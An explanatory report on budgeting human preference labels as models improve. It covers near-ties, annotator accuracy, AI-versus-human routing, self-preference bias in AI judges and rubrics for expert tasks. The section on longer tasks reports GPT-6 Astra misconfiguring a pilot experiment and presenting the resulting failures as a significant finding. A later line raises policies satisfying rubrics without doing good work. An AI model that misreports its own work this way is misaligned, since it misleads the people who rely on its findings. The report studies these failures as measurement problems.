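Models change during labelling, so a division of the budget that suits an early version may waste money on a later one. As a model improves, its responses become harder to tell apart, and older labels cover responses it no longer writes. AI judges can take over more comparisons, while people start asking for longer and more specialised work. Researchers have measured parts of each change, but none of the experiments described so far was designed to repeat one budget test on a series of stronger models. Most advice on shifting the budget is therefore inferred from separate observations.

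### When responses become harder to tell apart

Llama 2's annotators rated how much better their chosen response was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better or unsure". Over 14 weekly batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to improvements in the models that wrote the responses, since it is hard to choose between two good answers.

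The prompts changed too, because the team asked annotators to start with simple requests and move on to complex ones. Some of those who marked "unsure" may therefore have been unable to judge a difficult answer. Paying an expert may settle a comparison quickly if one answer is clearly better but ordinary annotators can't see why, whereas no extra spending will find a winner if the answers are equally good. A developer could send a few hundred "unsure" pairs to experts to find out which case is more common.

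Suppose annotators pick the better response 75% of the time for an early model and 60% of the time for a later one. If they judge independently and the developer takes the majority vote, one pair needs this many labels:

| Chance that the majority is right | Labels at 75% accuracy | Labels at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 1 | 11 |
| At least 90% | 7 | 41 |
| At least 95% | 9 | 67 |

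With 9,000 labels, the developer could settle 1,000 pairs at 95% confidence for the early model, but only 134 for the later one. For high confidence, the number of labels is roughly proportional to

p × (1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the chance that a single label is right. This is 3 at 75% accuracy and 24 at 60%, an eightfold increase.

Training a reward model doesn't require certainty about each pair. By the earlier calculation, a label with 75% accuracy gives 0.19 bits of information about which response is better, while one with 60% accuracy gives 0.03 bits, so the developer needs about 6.5 times as many labels at 60% accuracy to get the same information.

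Repeat labels become less wasteful as annotator accuracy falls. At 75% accuracy, three votes on one pair give 79% as much information as single votes on three pairs. At 60% they give 96%, provided the developer trains on all three votes. Three votes are then better value if preparing a pair costs more than about 6% of the price of a label, compared with 46% at the higher accuracy. This favours collecting more votes per pair, but the effect is calculated, not measured, and the calculation assumes that annotators make independent mistakes.

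Avoiding near-ties altogether may use less of the feedback budget. Touvron and colleagues argue that a reward model's accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy. A developer can look for clearer differences by sampling more responses to each prompt.

As the difference between successive models shrinks, evaluation benefits more from labelling new prompts than from relabelling the same ones. If people prefer a new version to the old one on 75% of prompts, nine prompts with one label each give a 95% chance that the majority favours the new version. If they prefer it on only 60% of prompts, the same chance requires 67 prompts. Collecting more labels on the original nine would not be enough, because the new version might happen to be worse on most of them.

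### When old labels describe an earlier model

Fresh responses help because they include better answers than the early model usually produced. Bai and colleagues used their final reward model to score helpfulness responses from the original models, the best-of-16 system and the policies they updated weekly. Average scores rose in that order, and the newer data contained far more responses at the top of the range. A reward model needs such examples to learn to distinguish very good answers from good ones.

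These scores probably overstate the improvement, because the reward model that produced them was trained on the same kind of labels as the policies. Crowdworkers also preferred the newer policies, but their preferences didn't match the reward model's predictions. The team's test with equal numbers of comparisons, described earlier, is stronger evidence.

The same reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of comparisons from the original models, 70% from the best-of-16 system and 67% from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues conclude that better responses are harder to tell apart, which fits the rise in near-ties for Llama 2. But the weekly policies also supplied the smallest share of the reward model's training data, which may have contributed to the lower agreement on their responses.

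Near-ties complicate the advice to watch for outdated labels by testing the reward model on each new batch. Touvron and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each grade of preference:

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

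The helpfulness model's accuracy would be 66% on a batch with equal numbers of all four grades. If the next batch were 40% near-ties, 30% slightly better, 20% better and 10% significantly better, the model's accuracy would fall to 62% even if it had become no worse at any grade. A developer should therefore compare accuracy within each grade before deciding that the old labels are out of date.

Outdated labels are a reason to use more rounds, and the experiments on timing support using at least a few. It is less certain how this changes with stronger models. When a new round is needed probably depends on how much the policy has changed since the last one, not on how good it is. If each update changes the responses less than the one before, rounds can be further apart. A new base model or a new skill, such as using software tools, could make much of the old data less relevant at once.

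Like old labels, the policy's old responses can be worth keeping. Up to the third version of Llama 2-Chat, the team trained each version only on the best responses sampled from the version before. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then added top responses from all earlier versions and reported considerable improvement, but gave no figures. A reward model had picked these responses, so keeping them required no more human labels.

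Meta also bought most of its labels late. Its weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as it hired more annotators and they became faster, and the last four weeks supplied 55% of the total. Near-ties were most common in those weeks, and at the accuracies in the earlier example, a late label gives less than a sixth as much information as an early one about which response is better. Late labels can still be worth more, because many early comparisons concern mistakes that the policy no longer makes. Meta's report doesn't measure this trade-off.

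### Sending people only some of the comparisons

If an AI judge can handle the easy comparisons for less than a cent each, a developer can save people for the rest. The difficulty is knowing which comparisons are easy before a person has looked at them. RLTHF, the method from Xu and colleagues that relabels doubtful pairs over several rounds, finds them in four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair according to written criteria.
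2. A reward model trains on these labels, then scores how strongly it agrees with each one.
3. Software keeps the labels with the strongest agreement. Where the reward model strongly favours the other response, the software reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the pairs next to these, where the disagreement is weaker.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most trusted AI labels, leaving out the doubtful ones in between. Each human label counts four times. The cycle then repeats from the scoring step.

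A reward model's predictions can differ from its training labels because it learns broad patterns. If GPT-4o picks the more accurate summary in 95 of 100 similar pairs, the reward model will learn to score accurate summaries higher, and its predictions will conflict with the other five labels, which are probably mistakes.

Xu and colleagues ran this process on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the whole. People supplied labels for 6% of the helpfulness and harmlessness data, or about 9,700 pairs, and for 7% of the Reddit summaries, or about 6,500. The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how often the result beat the same model before DPO:

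| Source of labels | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF outperformed training on a full set of human labels, but no annotators took part in the experiment. The "human" labels came from existing datasets. The team had first trained a reward model on them and reversed the labels that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of the first dataset and 20% of the second. This made the labels unusually easy for a reward model to predict. Real annotators would also make more mistakes on the doubtful pairs that RLTHF sends them. The figures of 6% and 7% are best treated as a lower limit on how much human labelling the method needs.

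Accuracy also depended heavily on how the developer used the human labels. In the five-round run described earlier, accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness data reached 87.7%. When the team counted each human label only once and kept the doubtful AI labels, the same amount of human work produced an accuracy of 75.8%, barely above the starting point, because the AI labels outnumbered the human corrections.

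*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a router, developed by the Allen Institute for AI, that chooses a mixture of human and AI labels for the whole dataset instead of judging pairs one at a time. The team collected human and GPT-4 labels for the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. For each mixture, they counted how many of the pairs sent to people had certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar responses. The team then fitted a simple regression to predict the reward model's score on the RewardBench benchmark from these counts. The router uses this regression to compare many possible mixtures without training a reward model on each, and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

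The best mixture used about 37% of the human labels and scored higher than MultiPref's full set. The team found similar patterns on other datasets, including HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a person, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for the AI judge. This is a reason not to send the hardest comparisons to ordinary annotators by default.

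The 37% figure leaves out the human labels used to build the router, about 40,000 in MultiPref. If the router saved 63% of the labels on new data, a developer would have to use it on about 63,500 comparisons to save that many, unless the original labels were also useful for training. The benchmark is another limitation, because a reward model with a better score may not produce a better policy.

Routing can use AI labels for breadth and human time for depth. With a budget of $100,000 for 100,000 comparisons, sending 37% to people and the rest to an AI judge leaves about $2.70 per human label instead of $1. Sending 6% to people leaves about $16 per label, which could pay for several opinions or a specialist. Both experiments measured savings in labels, but neither tested spending those savings on greater depth, so the benefit of doing so is inferred.

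Annotators will also appear to get worse under such a system. If they are right on 85% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, their accuracy on an even mix is 72.5%. Once the AI judge takes all the easy pairs, their accuracy drops to 60%, even though they are as good as before.

### How far to trust an AI judge

An AI judge's mistakes do the most harm when they follow a pattern. RLTHF sends people the pairs on which a reward model disagrees with the AI judge. If the judge consistently favours long answers, the reward model will learn to do the same, so the two will agree and those pairs won't be sent to people for checking.

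Models can rate their own answers too highly, a tendency called self-preference. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet models preferred their own output to better human work.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the same tendency in medicine. For each answer, it compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the ranks given by outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, and it favoured other answers from its own model family by about as much. Removing the list of scoring criteria did not weaken the effect. Telling judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers very little protection.

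Better LLM judges may still favor their own outputs. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the study found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

Some of what looks like self-preference is ordinary error. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may also fail to see that its answer is wrong, and would make the same mistake when judging another model's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used models of similar ability to adjust for this. On MATH500, the adjustment lowered Qwen2.5 72B's measured self-preference from 54.1% to 20.0%, and 5 of the 11 models had self-preference at or below zero. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, self-preference remained statistically significant for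 7 of the 11. The bias is real, but measurements without such an adjustment can exaggerate it and attribute it to the wrong models.

If one policy wrote both responses in a training pair, a judge's preference for its own model family favours them about equally and should largely cancel. It won't cancel when the pair compares a response from the judge's family with one from another model or a person, as often happens with a mixed pool of models. This is a reason to use a judge from a different family or have people judge such pairs, although the studies of self-preference did not test its effect on a trained policy.

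An AI judge may also disagree with a developer's annotators for reasons unrelated to self-preference. GPT-4 matched the choices of Meta's annotators on 58.6% of Llama 2 helpfulness comparisons, while Meta's reward model, trained on their labels, matched 63.2%.

Part of the human budget should therefore go to comparisons that look easy. RLTHF includes such a check, but it covers less than 0.1% of the pairs, which is at most 161 in the larger dataset. If people agreed with the AI judge on 90% of those, the estimated agreement rate would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a judge that gets the task wrong, but not a consistent mistake on 2% of pairs. Checking 1,000 random pairs would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points and cost about $1,000.

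### When tasks become longer and more specialised

Llama 2's comparisons became longer as well as closer. Between the first batch and the last, the average response grew from 159 tokens to 259, and the average conversation, including one response, grew from 547 to 1,008, partly because the team asked for more conversations with several turns. If an annotator rereads the whole conversation and both responses, a comparison would cost $1.17 in the first batch and $2.09 in the last at the Google Cloud rate used earlier.

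That increase is small compared with the step from a chat response to a piece of professional work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the Epoch tests, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The team scored each model on the share of rubric items it met, and the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Evaluating this work took more effort than running most standard benchmarks.

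One mistake they found helps explain the effort. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A judge comparing two polished write-ups could easily choose this one. To catch the mistake, the judge would have to check the settings and know what they should have been. Work like this favours fewer, more thorough judgments, because several quick ones may all miss the same flaw.

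As models take on longer tasks, the best number of responses per prompt depends on how long each task takes to design relative to how long each response takes to check. Suppose scores vary four times as much within tasks as between them. If an expert needs four hours to design a task and one hour to check each response, the earlier cost formula gives four responses per task. If the task is a one-line request for a report, and the report takes an hour to check, the formula gives one response per request. The formula is only a rough guide for training, but it shows why longer tasks don't always call for more responses per task.

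Specialists can also spend their expensive time writing rubrics. Suppose a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour to check a report, so a comparison of two reports costs $100. A budget of $12,000 then buys 120 comparisons. If the specialist instead spends three hours writing a rubric for each task, the same budget covers 40 tasks, and an AI judge can score any number of attempts at them for little more. A rubric costs as much as three comparisons, so it is cheaper for any task that would need at least four.

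A rubric may also stay useful longer than a comparison, because it describes what a good response needs and so still applies after the policy changes, whereas a comparison covers two particular responses. Software checks, such as a set of tests that a program must pass, also still apply. This would reduce the need for new rounds of human labels, although people would have to check whether the policy had learned to satisfy the rubric without doing good work. The prices here are invented, and the advantage over comparisons is inferred. Rubrics also don't remove the judge's bias, as the medical results show.

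AI can also help a person judge instead of replacing them, for example by listing possible errors for them to check. By the calculation in bits, help that raised accuracy from 60% to 75% would let each label provide up to 6.5 times as much information. But if all the annotators rely on the same assistant, they may repeat its mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the labels are correct. An assistant from the same family as the policy might also miss the policy's weaknesses. To check for these problems, a developer could withhold the assistant on a random tenth of the items and compare both sets of labels with a careful expert review.

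The tasks worth paying people to label will keep changing. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Similarly, once people accept nearly every response to a type of request, a small random check is enough to catch a decline, and the developer can spend the rest of that money on requests where the model still fails.
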